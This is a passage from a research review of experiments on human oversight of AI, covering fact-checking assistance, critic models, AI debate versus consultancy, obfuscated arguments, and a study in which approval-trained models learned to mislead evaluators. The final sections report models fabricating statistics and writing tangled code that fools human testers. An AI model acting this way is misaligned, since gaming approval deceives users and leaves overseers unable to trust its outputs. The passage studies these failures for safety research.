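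The meta-analysis suggests using people only where they are better than the AI. Jain and colleagues tried this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The AI checker, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. The human raters were recruited online and had no special training in fact-checking.

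| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with people judging its unsure cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

(The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI checker.)

People judged the 280 sentences on which the checker's confidence was 62% or lower. On these sentences, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and the majority judgement of the people was right 71.3% of the time. Because these were only 15% of all the sentences, the gain of about 11 points raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

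Dividing the work this way leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected, however good the human reviewers are. Judging from the figures, the checker was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no person looked at. In the best arrangement, these mistakes make up about three-quarters of the remaining errors.

### Evidence without a verdict

People did better on the doubtful sentences when they saw some of the checker's work, but the effect depended on which part they saw. Jain and colleagues compared ten groups. One had no help, and the others saw combinations of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, or a pair of opposing arguments. The table shows three groups' results on the 280 doubtful sentences. The 45% follows from the other figures.

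| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The group that saw the checker's verdict moved towards it whether or not it was right. When the checker was right, seeing the verdict helped more than seeing the evidence alone, but the checker was least reliable on these sentences, so the losses nearly cancelled the gains. Quoted evidence raised accuracy when the checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A checker can collect the right quotations and then misread them, and a person who sees only the quotations may read them correctly. Search results alone made no reliable difference, so the useful part of the checker's work seems to have been selecting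 the relevant passages.

The checker's wrong verdicts misled raters despite warnings. Raters read in several places that the AI's information could be misleading, and some could double their pay by scoring at least 80%. On the sentences that the checker got wrong, the bonus helped unaided raters slightly, but raters who saw the verdict still did much worse than unaided raters.

The final step from 89.3% to 91.3% is weaker evidence than the comparison in the table. The raters who saw the evidence worked later than the unaided raters and included people who had taken part before, so some of the gain may have come from practice. In a third round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. When practised raters judged the doubtful sentences unaided, overall accuracy was 90.3%, and showing them the evidence raised it only to 90.5%. Showing them everything, including the verdict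 and its confidence score, reduced individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Jain and colleagues attributed the change to skill. Practised raters had probably learned to find much of the evidence themselves, so they had less to gain from being shown it, while the verdict was as misleading as before. Dividing the work between people and AI still helped, because practised raters remained better than the checker on sentences where its confidence was low. The best form of help therefore depends on how good the evaluators already are, and a developer would have to test it again as they improve. Every version of the help also made people slower.

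### A larger test with newer models

Fact-checking may be unusually well suited to this approach. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested it on 3,957 questions from eight datasets, choosing tasks on which both people and models make many mistakes. The questions covered topics such as facts about different cultures, lies told by models, and plans that might be unsafe for an AI agent to carry out. The 416 raters worked alone or with one of two kinds of help, and the researchers took the most common answer among three raters.

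People alone were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78%. In the earlier study *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, and combining their verdicts was only 0.4 points more accurate than using the AI alone.

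One kind of help showed raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short reason. The other used Gemini to split the question into smaller ones and answer those it was confident about, leaving the rest to the rater. Both changed which questions raters got right but had little effect on overall accuracy.

| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
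|---|---|---|
| People alone, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| With possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| People alone, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| With smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

People with help did better when the model was right but much worse when it was wrong, which is when a second opinion matters. Overall accuracy alone would not have shown this. Shi and colleagues describe the comparisons as observational, so they can't be sure that the help caused the differences.

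Two results may explain why neither method worked well. Offering several answers was meant to help people notice when the model's top-ranked answer was wrong. But when that answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another, even though they couldn't see the ranking. Splitting up the question was meant to give people the parts where the model's confidence was low, but on the cultural questions Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

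Shi and colleagues also tried to decide, question by question, whether to use the person's answer or the model's. They tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always using the person's answers or always using the model's, whichever were more accurate overall. The models' confidence was less informative on these tasks than in Jain and colleagues' study, where the checker's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. Without a reliable signal of when the model is wrong, nobody knows which questions to give to people.

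### Critics that look for mistakes

An AI critic lists possible flaws in an answer for people to check. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise summaries. In one example, the summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. A reader who has the story can confirm this error much faster than they could find it on their own.

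People who were given a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. The increase was about the same for summaries that people had written to be misleading, with planted flaws that the researchers knew about. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though these were harder to fault. But the models' ability to explain flaws did not clearly catch up with their ability to recognise flawed answers. Saunders and colleagues concluded that models may be able to detect problems that they don't report.

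McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, extended the idea to computer programs. They paid programmers to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug. The researchers then trained a model called CriticGPT on people's ratings of critiques. Raters were given the bug descriptions so that they could tell whether a critique had found the real problem. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT found many more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They made fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

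Critic models also report bugs that don't exist. A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. People who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, but not more complete than CriticGPT's own. Their reviews included fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT's. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

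In another test, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had marked as flawless. Most of this data had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The gap suggests that raters had missed many flaws, but it probably overstates how much the critic helped. The 24% covers only answers where the critic reported a problem, and some raters may have believed in problems that weren't there.

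McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on ratings made with CriticGPT's help, so they did not directly test whether it improves training. They warn that critic models might introduce consistent biases of their own. The programs in the study were also short, and deliberately hidden bugs differ from the mistakes that models make naturally.

### Help that people can check

The most useful help in these experiments gave people something they could check for themselves, such as a passage in a story, a quotation from a website or a specific bug. When the help gave them a conclusion, they mostly moved towards it. This fits earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which found that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI, but reduce overreliance when checking its output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A layperson can confirm in seconds that a quotation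 supports a sentence, but might need more time than the experiment allowed to confirm an argument about surgery.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a simple task, labelling data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

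*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely on AI less if they have to decide before seeing its advice. This protects them only if their first opinion is informed. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers all answered before seeing GPT-4's answer, but they hardly knew the subjects and followed GPT-4 anyway. Experts may benefit more. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts graded teaching videos, saw an AI judge's scores and explanations, and graded the videos again. Eight became more accurate and none became clearly worse. No comparison group graded the videos twice without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from grading a second time. The improvement was also smaller when measured against reference grades that people had produced without AI.

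Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can backfire when the person and the AI make the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's suggestion matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, it reinforced the mistake. An evaluator who treats agreement as confirmation will become more confident in a shared mistake.

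Even when people can check the evidence an assistant gives them, its reliability depends on who or what selected it. Jain and colleagues' software guaranteed that the quotations were genuine, but not that they were representative. Their checker had learned from careful human fact-checkers, and its training gave it no incentive to mislead. A model trained with rewards for winning approval could select genuine quotations that all supported a wrong conclusion, and a person who checked every quotation would find nothing false.

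## Experiments in which people judge a debate between two AIs

In a debate, a second AI gains by supplying evidence the first one left out. Irving and colleagues hypothesized that this makes lying harder than refuting a lie, because the liar needs a story that is consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs only one fact that contradicts it.

The bet fails if the opponent can't locate the error or the judge doesn't accept the correction.

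### One debate from question to verdict

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used skilled people, most of them from New York University's debate team, as stand-ins for future AI debaters. The debaters could read a science-fiction story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine.

In one story, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents, and the question was why. One debater argued that Pashkov wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the other argued that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge initially gave each answer a 50% probability.

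The second debater opened by quoting Pashkov's remark to the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The first quoted a later scene in which the Cubans have been arrested with a cache of arms and complain that a Russian framed them. The judge moved to 70% for the American answer, objecting that the first debater's quotation hadn't mentioned arms. The debater pointed out that it had, and the judge apologised and moved to 60% for the scapegoat answer. In the third round, the first debater noted that the arrest came after the sale, and quoted lines in which Pashkov takes an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car. The second debater quoted more of the sale scene. The judge finished at 99% for the scapegoat answer, which was correct.

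Another judge considered the same question in a consultancy, where a single person argued for the American answer. The judge suspected that something was missing and asked what a debater on the other side would quote. The consultant mentioned the arrest but not the planted invoice. After eleven rounds, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, saying that evidence might be hidden.

Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts because they illustrate the argument for debate well. Only average results can show whether debates usually go this way, and the earliest averages were discouraging.

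### Arguments that nobody has to defend

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words and a question with two possible answers. Some workers saw only the story. Others also saw short passages that hired writers had picked out to support each answer, and a third group saw the passages and the writers' arguments. The passages made workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Jain and colleagues later found something similar in fact-checking, where quoted evidence helped people more reliably than the AI's reasoning and verdict.

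The writers had argued independently, without answering each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added a written rebuttal to each argument and let judges decline to answer. Judges who saw only the passages were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. Those who also read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers penalised wrong answers more heavily, both groups of judges declined about a fifth of the questions and made almost the same number of mistakes. Annotators who read a sample of the arguments rated those for right answers more highly than those for wrong ones, so weak arguments for the right answers don't explain the result.

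These judges could read part of the story themselves, and they may have learned more from it than from the arguments. The writers also knew the exchange would end after one rebuttal, so a misleading rebuttal would go unanswered.

### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. They hid the story from the judge, let the judge ask questions, and let the judge decide when to stop, so that debaters always had to expect another reply. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates took an average of 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant, and the comparison wasn't cleanly randomised, because the researchers added consultancy several months into the project and the pool of debaters changed during that time.

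The judges' confidence was less impressive than their accuracy. The researchers scored each judge by

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Someone who says 50% at the outset and stops scores −1. A judge who is 99% sure scores almost 0 if right and −6.6 if wrong, before any deduction for length. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. The typical consultancy judge would therefore have done better by declaring ignorance at once, despite picking the right answer three times out of four. Extra rounds account for at most about 0.2 of this, and the rest comes from giving wrong answers too much confidence. Debate judges had the same fault to a lesser degree: when they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

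When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 debated poorly, and over a third of the material it quoted in debates had already appeared. On the question about Pashkov, both copies of the model kept returning to the line about disturbances near the United States, and after four rounds the judge still gave each answer a 50% chance. GPT-4 was also less persuasive than people when arguing for the wrong answer in a consultancy. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 60% when a person argued for the wrong answer.

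In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had more success with AI debaters. They had a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, write sixteen versions of each argument, and another model selected the most persuasive. Human judges who couldn't see the story were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with neither. If a developer had kept only the verdicts that judges of fixed transcripts gave with at least 75% confidence, 94% of them would have been correct, but they would have covered only 65% of the questions. On the other 35%, judges must have been right roughly 77% of the time.

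Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference to their accuracy. This makes the lack of questioning a less likely explanation for the results of the first experiments, and the hidden text a more likely one.

### Does debate improve as debaters do?

If lying is harder than refuting a lie, improving both debaters should help the honest one more. Khan and colleagues tested this with a model as judge, varying which model debated and how many versions of each argument it wrote. As debaters became more persuasive, the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew and the judge became more accurate. By contrast, as consultants became more persuasive, they gained more when arguing for the wrong answer, and the judge became less accurate.

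The mistakes in the experiment with human debaters also suggest that greater skill would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, which a better debater might have found. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a better consultant would hide it more successfully. But dishonest debaters would also become more skilled, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that strong dishonest strategies may exist that their debaters never discovered.

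Both teams relied on software that verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and a judge who had never read the original couldn't tell. Outside reading tests, debaters would need some equivalent, such as a program both sides can run or a published source the judge can open. The AI debaters had also been trained in ways that favour honesty, so their behaviour is a limited guide to how a model would act if it were trying to deceive.

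### Judges who already have an opinion

People have views about vaccines before a debate begins, but not about Pashkov. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single consultant. The AIs could cite scientific sources. The claims were harder than the usual slogans, so holding mainstream views wasn't enough to judge them correctly, and both groups began with a little over 60% correct.

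Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across the same number of consultancies. The fall was larger among mainstream judges, whose accuracy dropped from 63% to 56% with consultancy but rose from 64% to 71% with debate. Sceptics improved with both, reaching 69% after debate and 64% after consultancy, a gap that could be due to chance.

Compared with consultancy, debate helped the mainstream judges only by making them less likely to abandon a right answer. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of all debates and 22.9% of all consultancies. Among sessions that began with a right answer, the shares were about 13% and 36%. Switches from a wrong answer to a right one were equally common in both formats, at between 15% and 16% of all sessions.

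Debate also left people with more realistic confidence. The Brier score, an average of the squared gaps between confidence and outcome (lower is better), was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. As in the hidden-story experiment, the average consultancy judge would have done better by always reporting 50%, which scores 0.25.

### Scientific claims with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater

Carro and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 507 participants. The questions were about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, read three rounds of argument from two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Claude knew more than the participants but, unlike the debaters in the story experiments, had no text that the participants couldn't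 see.

Among the 92 people in the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% (53 right answers out of 92) is modest. Guessing would give 50% on average, and would do at least as well as the group about one time in eleven. The group also started below chance, which left it more room to improve than the consultancy group. The changes of mind are better evidence that debate had an effect. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched, compared with only 4 of the 38 who started with the right one. In the consultancy group, 16 of the 39 people who started with the wrong answer switched, almost the same rate as the 18 of 41 who started with the right one.

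Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For instance, after a debate about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the second question might be about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to the new question, since the final score is close to the 57.6% in the basic condition. But the margin of error on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so it's hard to tell whether the benefit carried over fully or only weakly.

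The highest human score, 65.3%, came from weighted voting, in which more confident judges count for more. The participants didn't actually vote together. The researchers afterwards sorted 216 of them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have decided. After the debates, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% with weighted votes (47 correct groups) and from 43.1% to 62.5% with equal votes (45 correct groups). The individuals in these groups gained 13 points from reading the debates, so voting added about six points to the improvement. This is mildly reassuring, since the earlier discussion of juries showed that voting can amplify a shared error. But a small sample of simulated votes can't show how juries would do against debaters looking for shared errors.

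In another condition, participants discussed the question in small groups after the debate. Their accuracy stayed at about 62–63%, but their confidence rose by another five points.

### How hard is consultancy to beat?

The four experiments that compare debate with consultancy agree closely on the size of the gap.

| | Before, or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
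| Michael and colleagues (human debaters) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% and 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% and 41% | 49% | 58% |

(Where there are two starting figures, the first is for the consultancy sessions and the second for the debates.)

A gap of nine or ten points looks like a solid result, but it depends on a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. From the breakdown that Rahman and colleagues publish, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions where the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of those where it didn't. In roughly equal numbers, these average 60%. If the consultant were right a share *q* of the time and people reacted to it in the same way, they would be right

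0.37 + 0.47*q*

of the time, which overtakes debate's 70% once *q* passes 0.7. For the human debaters, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 86%.

Open consultancy is harder to beat because a good model that chooses its own answer usually argues for the correct one. Many current models would pass these thresholds on many subjects.

Accuracy isn't all that matters, though. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions like those on COVID-19 and gets 900 right. Suppose judges then either treat its answers as they treated the consultant's, or see each answer debated and reach the truth 70% of the time.

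| | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 755 | 631 |
| Wrong answers approved | 63 | 30 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 7.7% | 4.5% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 79% | 70% |

Debate's accuracy is nine percentage points lower than consultancy's, and approving every answer would beat both, at 90%. Debate lets through half as many wrong answers but rejects 124 more right ones. The example probably understates both consultancy's accuracy and the number of wrong answers it lets through, because people would defer more to an adviser with a good record. Debate would be the better choice for someone filtering training data, who can easily replace a rejected answer, but the worse one for someone who just wants an answer.

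Michael and colleagues defend their baseline as a worst case of training on human approval. A model trained that way might argue for falsehoods on the questions where people can't catch it, and its accuracy on other questions would not make it trustworthy on those. That is a fair reason to study consultants who lie, but it means the experiments test resistance to deception and are a poor guide to whether debate would improve on an ordinary assistant today. Kenton and colleagues add that a method meant for training should be checked for how much it amplifies a model's existing mistakes.

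*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) introduced a different baseline called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer but neither advocate responds to the other. Any advantage debate has over this baseline must come from refutation. According to Recchia and colleagues, double consultancy was the strongest of the alternatives to debate that Arnesen, Rein and Michael tried, so part of debate's apparent benefit over a single consultant may come simply from hearing both sides.

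### When debate has something to offer the judge

Accuracy after debate was 84–88% in the experiments with a hidden story and 58–70% in the other two. The questions differed too much for a strict comparison, but the kind of evidence judges saw may explain the gap. A debater can show the judge the decisive passage from a hidden story, and the judge only has to read it. Judging a scientific claim is harder because the judge has to weigh competing assertions from two AIs that both sound well informed.

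Experiments with models as judges support this explanation. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of results from Kenton and colleagues, when no text was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It made no difference on code and logic tasks where the critic had no such advantage.

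Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge their debates, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that could be chance, and that of the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models already knew the answers, so they had little to learn from debate. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, whereas the accuracy of people who held the false belief rose from 20% to 44%. A model instructed to believe something may not behave like a person who believes it. Even so, a developer who replaced the human judges with a cheaper model couldn't assume that debate would still help.

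### Arguments too tangled to refute

The most serious objection to the bet came from early trials with human debaters. Michael and colleagues describe Barnes and Christiano's 2020 experiments at OpenAI, in which people debated mostly physics questions with counterintuitive answers. The dishonest debater could build a long argument out of many small steps. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither could confidently say which step was wrong. Buhl and colleagues worry about arguments of this kind, which are called obfuscated arguments.

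Suppose such an argument has a hundred steps and exactly one is false. If the honest debater can challenge only one step and doesn't know where the error is, they have a 1% chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, the judge examines a sound step and finds nothing wrong. If arguments stand unless someone refutes them, the dishonest debater wins 99 times out of 100. Distrusting every long argument would prevent this, but it would also prevent honest debaters from establishing anything that takes a hundred steps to prove. The judge can't apply a different rule to honest arguments because they can't tell them apart from dishonest ones.

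Michael and colleagues suggest letting judges remain undecided when they can't follow a debate. Judges in their experiment reported probabilities, so a confused judge could stay near 50%, and a developer could discard the verdict. In the worst case, judges would decide only when one side had proved its answer. This would leave unresolved the questions that most need a long argument, and it depends on judges knowing when they can't follow one. The judges in the experiment were overconfident, which is a reason to doubt that they would know. Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but they used questions about short stories, which rarely need a hundred steps of argument and can often be settled by a single quotation.

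*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, still breaks the claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover must then challenge one of these estimates, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither side can tell which of the hundred steps is wrong, the estimator can call each of them 99% likely, and the prover can't tell which estimate is badly wrong. If the steps are treated as independent, a hundred steps at 99% leave only 37% confidence in the conclusion, so the tangled argument no longer wins.

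However, the estimator can cast the same slight doubt on an honest argument. The prover can overcome this doubt only with an argument that still holds when every estimate is slightly off, such as one that rests on several separate lines of evidence instead of a single long chain of reasoning. The mathematical guarantee assumes that true claims have such arguments. This is plausible for some scientific questions but much less so for a long calculation or a proof, where one false step can undo the result.

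## Experiments that train models on approval

In most of the experiments so far, the evaluators' verdicts were not used to train the model that wrote the answers. To test whether rewarding approval makes a model more convincing without making it more correct, researchers have to train a model on approval and compare how well people judge its answers before and after the training.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Other researchers have since found faults in the paper's training set-up.

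### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The first is whether the answer is correct, which is what the developer wants. The second is the judgement of a person with limited time. The third, which is used in training, is an automatic imitation of that judgement. A model can exploit the imitation without fooling anybody. For example, an earlier model trained on a crude automatic score wrote barely readable summaries. The danger is greater if answers that score well on the automatic reward also convince people.

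For the reading task, a small version of Meta's Llama 2 answered two-option questions about the QuALITY stories and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it in two runs, each with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such stories, and the general one from users' comparisons of two models' replies on the website Chatbot Arena.

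For the programming task, a small DeepSeek model wrote solutions to problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed every official test (34 on average). No large collection of human verdicts existed for this task, so training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This approximated how people in a pilot study had checked each program, using two or three simple tests of their own. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

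The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, written by the models before and after training. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each reading question and could refer to the story. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice and didn't know which model had written the answer. Wen and colleagues had already dismissed recruits who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued.

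Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the verdicts a good deal.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

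The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Without this restriction, the rate would have risen if training had fixed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones, even if no answer had become more persuasive.

Evaluators seem to have tried at least as hard with the trained models. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the run, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

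The table also shows that the task-specific reward had a different effect from the other two. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, the rise in approval equals the extra wrong answers approved plus the extra right ones, and the rise in errors equals the extra wrong answers approved minus the extra right ones. For the task-specific reward, this gives about 11 more wrong answers approved per hundred judged, and about 5 fewer right ones. Evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss, although some of their errors on right answers were "not sure" responses, which counted as rejections. In the other two runs, approval of right answers hardly changed, and nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong answers.

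### How the wrong answers persuaded

Before training, the reading model's wrong answers were often easy to spot. It might begin by defending one option and finish by defending the other, or quote evidence that had nothing to do with its answer. After training, it argued consistently for a single option and chose or invented more convincing evidence. In one case, it defended a wrong answer about publishers' income with a long quotation full of statistics, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The evaluator wrote that the statistics supported the answer, but they concerned the benefits to national economies, not what publishers earn.

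The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. For one problem, the original model's program passed 58% of the official tests but failed the first test an evaluator tried. The trained model's program passed 27% of the official tests but all of the evaluator's tests. The trained model also avoided mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

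One would expect this pattern from the training signal. Rewarding a model for passing two easy tests teaches it to pass easy tests, and the evaluators mostly wrote easy tests too.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness and asked people to judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect signals. The reading model got better at choosing answers but not at explaining them, so evaluators often said they were unsure.

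The researchers also tried to detect the misleading answers from the models' internal activity. Their method identified the bad output of a model deliberately trained to write flawed code nearly perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the models in this experiment. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss persuasion that a model learns without anyone intending it.

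### Were the models able to be right?

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll originally wanted to build on this work, but when they re-ran the code for the reading task, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They explain why in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR.

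The stories average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the software gave the model fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to determine the answer, and it classified the text as insufficient in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

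These faults made it almost impossible for correctness to improve. Suppose the model can work out the answer in 13% of cases and has to guess between two options in the rest. Even if it uses its information perfectly, it will score only about 57% (0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5), unless it picks up hints from the wording of the options. Because the model could gain so little by being right more often, the main way left to earn reward was to become more persuasive.

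Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the general reward model the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

They conclude that the missing information entirely caused the original result, but their own follow-up test makes that doubtful. When they kept the new model and removed the information again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They define exploiting the reward as requiring accuracy to fall, so the model was not exploiting it, and changing the model or the prompt must also have made a difference. But the result still fits Wen and colleagues' claim that approval rises without correctness rising, since the reward rose while accuracy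 stayed near chance.

The programming task had milder faults. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model. The critics have said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on this task.

The original authors replied that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They compared this to the debate experiments in which judges couldn't read the story. They still regard the behaviour as unintended, but accept that the line between intended and unintended behaviour is debatable.

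The comparison with debate is weak, because judges in those experiments saw quotations that software had verified, and an opponent could point out omissions. The reward model had neither. The point about realism is stronger, since hurried raters often approve work without reading the source. But a developer would normally try to avoid training a model on questions it can't answer. The paper didn't explain the cut stories either, although its table of training data lists only the question and the options as the model's input.

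The faults in training don't invalidate the human results. The evaluators could see the whole story, yet they approved many more wrong answers from the trained models. Arguments that earned high scores from a reward model that couldn't check them also persuaded people who could, at least in the three minutes they had. This is good evidence that models trained on an automatic signal can learn to persuade people.

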